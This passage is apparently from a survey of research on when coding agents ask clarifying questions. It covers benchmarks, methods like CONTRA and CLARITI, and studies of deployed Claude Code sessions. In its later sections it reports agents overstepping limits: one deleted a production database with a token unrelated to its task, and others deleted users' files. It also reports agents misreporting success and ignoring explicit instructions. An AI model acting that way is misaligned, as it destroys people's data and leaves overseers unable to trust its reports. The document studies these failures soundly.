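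ClarifyGPT can also miss an ambiguity. If the model assumes ascending order every time, all its programs agree and ClarifyGPT asks no questions. CATWAY's unanimous votes had the same problem.

### Approving a test instead of answering a question

TiCoder shows the user an input with a possible output and asks whether the output is right. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced the idea, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues later tried it with programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). In their example, the user requests a function that returns true if a string contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore, but doesn't say how many sequences there may be. TiCoder asks whether `aa_bb_cc` should return true, and if the user says no, it discards every candidate program that accepts that string.

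TiCoder chooses the test that divides the candidate programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. It scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger one. If three of ten programs pass and seven fail, the score is 3/7. If five pass and five fail, the score is 1, and either answer removes half the programs.

Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, one with each version of the tool. In every task, they had to pick the one correct program out of up to five suggestions.

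| | Correct | Mental load (0–100) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the suggestions only | 40% | 45 | 328 s |
| First accepts or rejects two tests | 84% | 28 | 284 s |
| First supplies the output for two tests | 64% | 30 | 254 s |

Accepting or rejecting tests significantly improved accuracy, while supplying outputs did not. Both reduced mental load, and the differences in time could be due to chance. The researchers chose tests that would remove at least one wrong program, so the study measures how much good tests help but not how often a model writes them.

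If the user answers a test wrongly, TiCoder throws away the correct program. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the right answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 was 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a test. They also report that up to five tests raised the share of problems solved by about 46 percentage points, but this was with a simulated user that took its answers from the correct program and so never made a mistake.

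### A benchmark with known gaps

To compare these methods, researchers need requests for which they know what information is missing. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 419 problems from online programming sites and deleted one to three pieces of information from each, 690 in all. For each deleted piece, they wrote a question that would recover it, such as how to break ties between equal scores. A judging model decides whether an agent's question matches one of these. If it doesn't, the agent receives the reply that nothing is unclear on that point.

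Most of the six models tested asked too few questions. The average task needed 1.65, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, and only 0.24 when it reasoned first. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions didn't address the gaps in the instructions. When a task had two gaps, the best model found both only 8% of the time. Success also depended on the kind of gap. Three models always asked about missing numerical precision, but without reasoning, no model asked about more than one in eight missing comparison rules, such as how to break ties.

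However, some of the deletions leave no real gap. One problem describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes one card. The researchers deleted a sentence stating that the stack always has a card to remove. A careful reader can work that out, because the stack can't run out before the last operation. In another problem, they deleted a sample showing that "ABC" should become "ABCBA", but the remaining text still asks for a shortest palindrome (a text that reads the same in both directions). The models wrote incorrect code for these problems, but they had no good reason to ask a question. A sensible agent would therefore score below 100% on recall.

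### How CONTRA tests a question

Many of the same researchers then developed CONTRA, which they published in October 2026. Instead of looking for disagreement among programs and then guessing its cause, it starts with a possible question and checks whether the answer matters:

1. The model lists possible questions over several rounds, merging duplicates, until two rounds in a row add nothing new or it reaches a limit. It writes two plausible answers to each question.
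2. It drops questions that have nothing to do with how the program must behave.
3. It drops questions that the request already answers. To do so, it must quote the text that supports one answer and rules out the other.
4. For each of the two answers to a remaining question, it writes three programs. The software runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers give different stable outputs for at least one input.
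5. The model asks one of the remaining questions at a time. After each reply, it chooses another or stops, because a reply can settle more than one question.

Take a request for a function that sorts a list of numbers. One possible question is whether the order should be ascending or descending. Given the list 3, 1, 2, the three ascending programs might return:

- 1, 2, 3
- 1, 2, 3
- 1, 3, 2 (because of a bug)

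The stable output is 1, 2, 3. If the three descending programs all return 3, 2, 1, the stable outputs differ and CONTRA keeps the question. CONTRA would drop a question about whether to use quicksort or merge sort, even if the model classified it as relevant, because both methods produce the same sorted list. If the request had said "from smallest to largest", the question about order would have failed the third step.

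Requiring two programs to agree makes bugs much less of a problem. With the same 10% chance of a mistake per program, at least two of three go wrong less than 3% of the time, and they would have to go wrong in the same way to produce a stable wrong output. The choice of inputs still matters. Keeping or removing repeated numbers makes no difference to the list 3, 1, 2, so CONTRA would wrongly drop the question of whether to keep them if none of its test lists contained a repeat.

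This is only a rough check of a question's value of information, because CONTRA doesn't account for how likely each answer is or how much harm a wrong guess would do. It would keep the question about sort order even if nearly every user wanted ascending order.

### Does CONTRA ask better questions?

The researchers tested CONTRA on the 419 tasks with gaps and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per task. They used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared CONTRA with ClarifyGPT, the two-agent method from *Ask or Assume?*, and a prompt that simply lets the model ask or write code. These are averages over the four models:

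| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask or Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA had the highest F1 with every model, where F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as HiL-Bench's Ask-F1. For example, when prompted directly, GPT-5.5 asked good questions but too few of them, with 59% precision and 15% recall. With CONTRA, its precision fell to 50% but its recall rose to 37%.

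The improvement in the code was much smaller. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the incomplete tasks with CONTRA and 62.5% with the direct prompt. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 57.3% and 56.1%. The precision and recall figures imply that GPT-5.5 asked about 500 questions with CONTRA and about 180 with the direct prompt, or dozens of extra questions for each additional correct program. The improvement was probably small partly because the models could already work out some of the deleted details. They may also have seen the original problems in training, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge about their own results.

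Running the programs improved F1 less than two other steps did. With GPT-5-mini, leaving it out lowered F1 by 2.8 percentage points, from 35.4% to 32.6%, and raised recall. Leaving out the check for questions that the request already answers lowered F1 by 6.2 points. Removing the step that reconsiders the remaining questions after each reply lowered it the most, by 8.7 points. A developer who can't run six programs per question could therefore get much of the benefit by reading the request carefully and taking the user's earlier replies into account.

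### What the checks cost

Each question that reaches the fourth step needs six programs and a set of inputs, so checking a long list of questions takes a lot of work. A lighter version, CONTRA-Flash, first chooses a promising question and then checks only that one. This reduced the number of questions checked by 66% to 96%. F1 changed by less than 2 points for three of the models, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 50.5% to 35.7%.

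The researchers also built a plugin for Claude Code that reviews the agent's choices after it has written the code. In one demonstration, the agent was asked to add support for the Brotli compression format to Requests, a Python library. The new feature needed version 1.25 or later of another library, but Requests accepts versions as old as 1.21.1. The agent didn't explain this in its final message, but the plugin listed it with four other decisions for a developer to review.

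That run cost $0.70, including $0.23 for the plugin. The plugin's report appeared about 130 seconds after the request, and the report itself took 90 of those seconds. A larger change would presumably cost more.

The plugin makes the agent state assumptions it would otherwise make silently. The researchers tested it on 40 small tasks from six Python projects and checked the final messages for three things: what the request had left open, what the agent did, and what else the user might have meant. Claude Code included all three for 3% of the decisions it reported without the plugin, and for 46% with it. The user learns of the assumption only after the agent has written the code, so the plugin suits choices that are easy to change.

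### Which missing details matter most?

Comparing outputs works best for small functions that take simple inputs and return a value. Mu and colleagues note that it doesn't suit programs that take images or files, or programs that return nothing. For repairs to large codebases, researchers have instead measured which details help an agent succeed.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied the notes that OpenAI's screeners had written about 112 badly underspecified SWE-bench issues. They found six kinds of missing information:

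- error information, such as an error message or a description of the wrong output
- expected behavior, meaning what the software should do instead
- implementation details, such as which function to change
- external references, such as documentation behind a link that the agent can't open
- steps to reproduce the fault
- version and environment, such as the version of Python

The paper's table and text disagree about which gap is the most common. The table lists error information as missing from 65% of the issues and expected behavior from 33%, but the text swaps these figures. The paper argues that the most common gap is not the most harmful one, but if the table is right, missing error information is probably both.

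To measure the harm, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite 500 complete issues, each in three versions that left out different kinds of information. An agent based on Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model, then attempted 700 of these versions without asking questions. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when nothing was missing.

The researchers then fitted statistical models that predict success from the kinds of information present, and used Shapley values to divide the credit among them. A Shapley value is the change in the prediction from adding one kind of information, averaged over every order in which the kinds could be added. Suppose, for example, that the predicted success rate is:

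- 20% with neither error information nor expected behavior
- 40% with error information only
- 30% with expected behavior only
- 60% with both

Error information adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 25. Expected behavior adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 15.

Error information had the highest average value, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098, expected behavior at 0.057 and external references at 0.036. An error message often names the file or line where the program failed, which gives the agent a place to start looking. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order only as a trend.

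The paper's prediction results also call for caution. It reports that its models predicted success correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. But if the agent failed 76% of the tasks, always guessing failure would be right 76% of the time, and the models would have added little.

### What makes a question answerable?

A question about an important detail is useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about the 500 shortened issues, and counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the full issue but not in the shortened one. They then looked for wording that was more common in answerable questions, and found four main traits:

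| Answerable questions | Example | Unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|
| Request evidence the user can share | Share the stack trace (the record of where the program failed) | What is the middleware execution order? |
| Ask for an exact value | Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? |
| Ask for as little as possible | Provide a 10-line script that shows the fault | Describe your entire architecture |
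| Ask for something the user can do or see | Run the tests and share the output | What would happen if you refactored? |

Asking more questions didn't consistently help. As their number grew, the success rate leveled off and the share of answerable questions fell.

This definition of "answerable" is narrower than the everyday one. If an agent asks for a test result that isn't in the full issue, the question counts as unanswerable, even though a real user could run the tests and report the result. The measure could therefore penalize some useful questions that would lead a person to find out something new.

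### Rewards in stages

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters whose only job is to write questions before another agent starts work. They first trained it on 3,000 examples. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 other issues, with four rewards between 0 and 1:

1. Not redundant: the share of questions that the shortened issue does not already answer.
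2. Diverse: the share of questions that don't resemble each other or recent questions about other issues.
3. Answerable: the share of questions that the full issue answers.
4. Relevant: the average weight of the kinds of information requested, based on the Shapley values. Error information has a weight of 1, for instance, and reproduction steps have 0.42.

The total reward is the average of the four scores. Suppose the model asks four questions. One is redundant, none are alike, two are answerable, and their average weight is 0.75. The total is (0.75 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 4, or 0.75. If three of the four questions were redundant, the model would fail the first stage and receive nothing for the rest, for a total of 0.25 / 4, or about 0.06.

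Checking for redundancy before answerability keeps a model from earning a high answerability score by asking for information it already has, since the full issue nearly always answers such questions. Unlike the HiL-Bench training experiment, CLARITI's training doesn't need people to label the gaps, because a judging model can compare the shortened issue with the full one.

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 shortened issues. Its training issues came from different projects, and GPT-5 played the user.

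| | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano asks | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 asks | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI asks | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved three more tasks than GPT-5, effectively a tie, but asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three-quarters of the performance the agent had lost because of the missing information.

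CLARITI seems to have done so by asking about different things. About 26% of its questions were requests for error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. In one issue, the Sphinx documentation tool put unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of correct and incorrect output, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked four questions, one of which required the user to know how the typesetting program inserts spaces. CLARITI can also ask nothing, as it did for one issue where all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable.

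Each part of the training seemed to matter. After training on the first 3,000 examples alone, the model's questions raised success only to 24.2%. Success was 32.0% without the reward for relevance and 24.4% without the reward for answerability. The 24.4% result is hard to explain, because the share of answerable questions was almost the same with the answerability reward (37%) as without it (34%). GPT-5 nano's questions were also 34% answerable, yet they raised success to 29.6%. Either the measure leaves out something important about a question, or chance has a large effect on results from 250 tasks.

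CLARITI asks all its questions before the work begins, so it can't deal with gaps that appear only later. The researchers also found it worse than GPT-5 at noticing gaps that require a deep understanding of the code.

### Counting the turns

Two agents can learn the same facts in very different numbers of turns. *ClarEval* measures this with Average Turns to Clarify, which records the turn in which the agent obtained each missing detail and averages those turn numbers, so lower is better. If a task lacks three details and an agent gets two of them in the first turn and the third in the fourth turn, it scores (1 + 1 + 4) / 3, or 2.

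This measure doesn't count details that the agent never asks about. An agent that gets one of the three details in the first turn and then starts coding scores 1, even though it lacks the other two. *ClarEval* therefore adds Efficiency-Adjusted Recall. Each detail obtained in turn t earns 1 / log₂(t + 1) points, which is 1 point in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.43 in the fourth. Dividing the total by the number of missing details gives 0.81 for the first agent and 0.33 for the one that stopped early.

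| | Details obtained | Average turns | Efficiency-adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95% | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.40 | 0.37 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 40% | 1.58 | 0.29 |

GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the type of data, wait for a reply, and only then ask about the sort order.

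Counting turns favors long lists of questions, however, because a message with ten questions uses a single turn even if the user needs half an hour to answer it. Real users may also skip some questions, as the simulated user in Dialogue-SWEBench did. CONTRA asks one question at a time, which uses more turns, but a reply can make later questions unnecessary. A short message with the two or three most important questions is probably a good compromise when the user is slow to reply.

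### Remembering earlier answers

An agent needs to ask some questions only once. When a user asks it to "normalize" some data, they may want the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or converted to the number of standard deviations from the average. A user who has always wanted standard deviations shouldn't have to explain that again.

In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn a user's habits. They simulated users who were each vague in a consistent way. Each model saw five earlier conversations in which a user's meaning had become clear, then received a new vague request from the same user. Across 12 models, this history raised the share of tasks solved in the first reply by an average of 15.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most, from 24.3% to 60.3%. Conversations were also 0.8 turns shorter. The share of tasks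 eventually solved rose by only 6.8 points, so the history mostly helped models solve tasks sooner.

Not all of this improvement came from knowing the user. The researchers also gave three models the same number of conversations with other users. They then tried adding a "gate", a separate model that decides whether the user's own history settles the question. The table shows the share of tasks solved in the first reply:

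| | No history | Other users' history | Own history | Own history with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 44.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 18.3% |

For GPT-5.5, other people's conversations helped almost as much as the user's own. It may have learned from them what these tasks usually involve, or become more likely to write code instead of asking first. GLM-5.2 gained another 12 points when the history was the user's own, which is better evidence that it learned the user's habits.

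Two general-purpose memory tools, mem0 and A-mem, did not consistently work better than simply including the old conversations. With mem0, GPT-5.5 solved only 11.7% of tasks in its first reply. Xu and colleagues suggest that such tools store facts and notes about a user without identifying patterns in what the user means by vague requests.

The simulated users never changed their habits, but a real person might want standard deviations in one project and a scale from 0 to 1 in the next. An agent that relied on the old answer would silently do the wrong thing. It can guard against this by stating the remembered answer as an assumption, for example "I used standard deviations, as in your last project".

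## What do deployed agents do, and what do their users want?

Coding agents rarely ask questions in everyday use. In a public collection of sessions from 2026, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts. Only some of these objections involved vague instructions. Some users also tell agents to stop asking for confirmation.

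### How often Claude Code asks

The largest study is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It draws on about 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Its unit of measurement is the turn, which starts when Claude begins work on a message and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the sessions, so Claude classified the difficulty of each task and the reason for each stop.

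Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but this rate rose more slowly, and Claude asked more often than users interrupted.

Claude asks questions more often on complex tasks, which Anthropic sees as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. The evidence is thin, because complex tasks probably involve more decisions per turn, so an agent that asked at random moments would also ask more often on them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The logs contain the questions Claude asked but not the ones it should have asked, so nobody can calculate precision and recall from them, as they could from a benchmark.

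Agents most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, so nearly half concerned something the request had left open. When users interrupted agents, 32% of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. An earlier question from the agent might have made some of these interruptions unnecessary.

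Users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. This is easy in a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But in early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and a wrong guess five minutes into such a turn could waste the remaining 40 minutes.

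*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, which asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, which is more often than it asked and the reverse of Anthropic's finding.

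Baumann and colleagues found a much lower rate of questions than Anthropic did, which surprised them, and they don't explain the difference. Developers who publish their sessions may use agents differently from other customers, and the two teams' models may have counted different kinds of stops as questions.

### What users have to correct

An unclear instruction is only one possible cause of a user's objection. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for causes in 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of which came from SWE-chat. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded nearly half of these because the conversation didn't contain enough evidence for them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

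The researchers separated code editor sessions from command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs. An episode could have more than one cause.

| Cause | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent did not follow a clear instruction | 36.5% | 30.0% | 48.5% |
| Impossible to tell from the log | 26.9% | 29.0% | 22.9% |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.4% | 17.7% | 11.2% |
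| Agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.1% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Agent went beyond the request | 9.5% | 10.7% | 7.3% |

The agent misread what the developer wanted in 27% of episodes, and 44% of these misreadings came from an underspecified instruction. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, but the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, a mistake that a single question would have prevented.

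But agents' failures to follow clear instructions caused more than twice as many episodes as underspecified instructions did. Asking more questions would not have fixed those failures, and in some cases the agent ignored an instruction to stop asking for confirmation. The exact shares are uncertain, because GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts about causes only 72% of the time.

Most episodes only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust in the agent. Just 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for instance by publishing a release without the required confirmation, so vague wording was not the main cause of the worst damage in this sample.

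The method misses any mistake that a developer never mentioned to the agent, including those the developer fixed by hand. If an agent changes CSV import and nobody notices, the log looks like a success. The study therefore probably understates the harm from unstated requirements, which an agent can violate without causing a visible error.

Coding agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests. In 4% of them, maintainers had not wanted the feature or had found the changes excessive. Another 2% fell into a category that includes agents misunderstanding reviewers' instructions.

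Misreadings may be more common than these low figures suggest, because maintainers often reject a change without giving a reason. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of the rejected pull requests had no clear feedback. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible reason for 33.1% of 353 rejections, and traced 35.7% to an observable failure by the agent, such as failing tests. A maintainer who sees that an agent has solved the wrong problem may ignore the pull request, so studies can't count it as a misreading.

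### Multiple-choice questions and plans

Claude Code can pause to request permission for an action or to ask the user a question, and the two are easy to confuse. A user who approves an edit to OpenRefine's import code allows the agent to change the file, but may not know that the agent also had to decide what to do about CSV import. The user would notice that decision only if the agent asked about it.

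Claude Code asks users questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains that users took too long to answer questions in plain text. The developers first tried attaching questions to the agent's plan, but this confused Claude because an answer could contradict the plan. They then asked Claude to write its questions in a special text format, but it sometimes dropped options or added sentences. The final version is a separate tool that displays the questions in a window and pauses the agent until the user answers.

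According to Anthropic, each use of the tool can present one to four questions with two to four options each. Applications can also let users type their own answer, which helps when none of the model's options matches what they meant. KnowNo's "an option not listed here" choice serves the same purpose.

Claude Code often hands part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works on it separately. In SWE-chat, 48% of Claude Code sessions involved at least one subagent. Subagents can't use AskUserQuestion, so a subagent that discovers a missing requirement has to report it to the main agent or guess.

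Users can also choose plan mode, in which Claude explores the project, asks questions and writes a plan, but doesn't edit the source code (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). In a good plan, the agent states its assumptions while they are still easy to correct. However, a plan for the OpenRefine repair would help only if it mentioned CSV import, and it could not cover gaps that appeared after coding began.

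In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that go beyond the request. The mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt specifically calls for them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that individual subscribers and teams would get this mode unless they chose another.

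Anthropic says that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. It graded harm from 0, for a fully reversible action in the local workspace, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. An unwanted change to CSV import would score close to 0 if the user could undo it. The comparison therefore provides evidence about destructive actions, but little about whether agents misread requests more often when they ask fewer questions.

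### What makers tell agents to do

AI developers' written guidance often discourages agents from stopping to ask. In a sample prompt for GPT-5, OpenAI told coding agents, "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". They were to act on the most reasonable assumption and document it for the user after finishing. OpenAI's stated reason was that the agent can always adjust later, which is true of most code edits but not of a deleted database or a sent email.

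OpenAI has since added exceptions. A sample prompt in *Using GPT-6.2* lets the agent stop to clarify if the scope of the task changes significantly, if it can't proceed, or if the user needs to make a decision. The agent should also stop before doing anything irreversible or destructive. For other gaps, the advice is to "Make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them". This is close to what decision theory would suggest, because a reversible mistake does less harm. But the advice doesn't specify when to state the assumptions, and a user who learns of a wrong one only at the end of a long task may have lost hours.

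The same guide still tells agents to "Bias towards action". OpenAI explains that GPT-6.2 Astra may respond to an unclear request by proposing a next step and waiting for confirmation, so the prompts are partly meant to correct its tendency to stop too readily.

One of OpenAI's suggestions is for developers to add a tool that lets the model send a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. Claude Code's question tool makes the agent wait for a reply, so an agent that asks something at midnight may do nothing until morning.

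Other advice may make assumptions harder to spot. In its guide to the Codex models, OpenAI tells developers to remove any prompting for an upfront plan or status updates, because these can make the model stop before the job is done. But a plan or an early update is where a user would be most likely to notice a wrong assumption in time to correct it.

Anthropic suggests prompts both for having Claude act on unclear requests and for having it ask questions first. The newsletter article *Official Claude Prompting* reproduces an optional prompt from the company's guide: "If the user's intent is unclear, infer the most useful likely action and proceed". The prompt also tells Claude to use its tools to find missing details instead of guessing. The guide offers another prompt for users who want Claude to wait for explicit instructions. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* suggests having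 Claude interview the user one question at a time before a project, with an example prompt to "prioritize questions where my answer would change the architecture". This is an informal way of choosing questions by their value of information.

Anthropic says in its study of autonomy that it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but auto mode nudges the same model to ask less. The behavior a user sees depends on both, and on any instructions the user adds, as the HiL-Dynamics tests with Codex showed. Anthropic describes getting agents to pursue the right goals, which includes knowing when to stop and ask, as "one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development".

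### When a wrong guess deletes data

PocketOS, a car-rental software company, lost its database in April 2026. The loss is unusually well documented because both PocketOS and the company that hosted its data published accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the company's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into login details that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. This required an access token, a kind of password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

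When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Models write such explanations after the fact, so this one may be only a plausible story. The command itself appears in both accounts, so it is not in doubt.

As far as the accounts show, nobody had told the agent how to repair the login problem, whether it could use tokens it came across, or whether the volume belonged to staging alone. Its rules forbade guessing, in capital letters, and also forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user had requested them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the second rule didn't strictly apply, although its purpose is obvious. The task didn't call for deleting anything, so the agent would have gone too far even if its guess about staging had been right.

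This affects how an operator should word a rule. If the agent really believed it was deleting a staging volume, "Ask before changing the live database" would not have helped, but "Ask before deleting any data" would still have applied. The broader rule works only if the agent follows it, though, and this agent had already ignored the rule against guessing.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, focuses on safeguards that don't rely on the agent's judgment. Crane complains that Railway had no tokens with limited permissions. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but concedes that the website didn't make clear which kind to choose. Users who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. It also recovered all of PocketOS's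 data, but only after Crane had spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports another case, in which asking about the instruction would not have helped. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had clearly told it to modify only a test copy. A Windows junction, a folder that looks ordinary but leads to another place on the disk, made the agent misjudge where the test copy ended. The agent needed to check where its folders led before deleting anything.

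Cross's main story is about William Baude, a law professor who lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes in November 2026 after asking Claude to renumber some pages. He recovered them from earlier versions saved in Dropbox. Renumbering pages gives an agent no obvious reason to delete files, so this too looks more like overreach than a reasonable reading of a vague request.

A rule to ask before every irreversible action might not produce many questions overall. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million taken by agents built on its models. But some agents would have to ask much more often than others. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so an agent that answers customers' emails all day would have to ask constantly.

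### Do people want to be asked?

Users want different things from an agent. Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. Such a user could probably answer most questions about the task. "Vague requesters" deliberately leave decisions to the agent, so an agent that asks them a question is returning a choice they meant to delegate. "Mind changers" switch goals partway through, so an answer they give at the start may soon be out of date.

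Tang and colleagues add that developers rarely give a complete specification upfront and often change direction when they see what the agent has produced. So users sometimes can't answer a question until they have something to look at. A quick first version with its assumptions stated may then reveal the requirement better than a question would. This reasoning applies only when a first version takes little work to make and is easy to discard.

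The form of a question matters too. In TiCoder's user study, programmers found the work less demanding when they could approve or reject a proposed test. Even people who are willing to answer may leave out what the agent needs, as they often did in Zhou's planning study.

For robots, Derner cites a user study reporting that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses. This is a reason to raise the loss for refusing in a table like CATWAY's, but not necessarily a reason for the robot to act more often. Suppose an instruction is either clear or infeasible. With Derner's original losses, the robot refuses if the instruction is less than 25% likely to be clear, acts if it is more than 67% likely, and asks in between. Doubling the loss from refusing a clear instruction, from 4 to 8, lowers the first threshold to 12.5% and leaves the second unchanged. The robot would then ask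 in some cases where it used to refuse, but would act only in the same cases as before. Because the study compared trying with refusing, it doesn't show whether people would be as happy with a question as with an attempt.

### Do agents disclose their assumptions?

In studies of real sessions, the closest measure of disclosure is the count of false reports of success. In Tang and colleagues' data, the agent misreported its work in 22.6% of episodes, for example by claiming that a feature worked when the developer could see that it didn't. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the overall rate of episodes per turn fell. The agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3% of the problems that were visibly resolved.

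Estimates of how common false reports are depend heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues counted about 3,600 misreporting episodes, which could affect up to 18% of sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-chat by the research organization Transluce that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of sessions. Much of the difference may be because Tang and colleagues counted any claim that a developer later contradicted, which would include honest mistakes.

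An agent can also report its success truthfully and still leave out an assumption. If it changes both TSV and CSV import and reports only that all the tests pass, the user doesn't learn that the agent made a choice about CSV. In the small test of CONTRA's plugin, Claude Code rarely explained such choices in full without the plugin.

SWE-chat contains users' requests, agents' edits and agents' messages, so researchers could use it to measure the same thing in real use. They would have to list the decisions each request left open, as SWE-RPG did for its benchmark tasks, and check whether the agent mentioned each one while the user could still change it.
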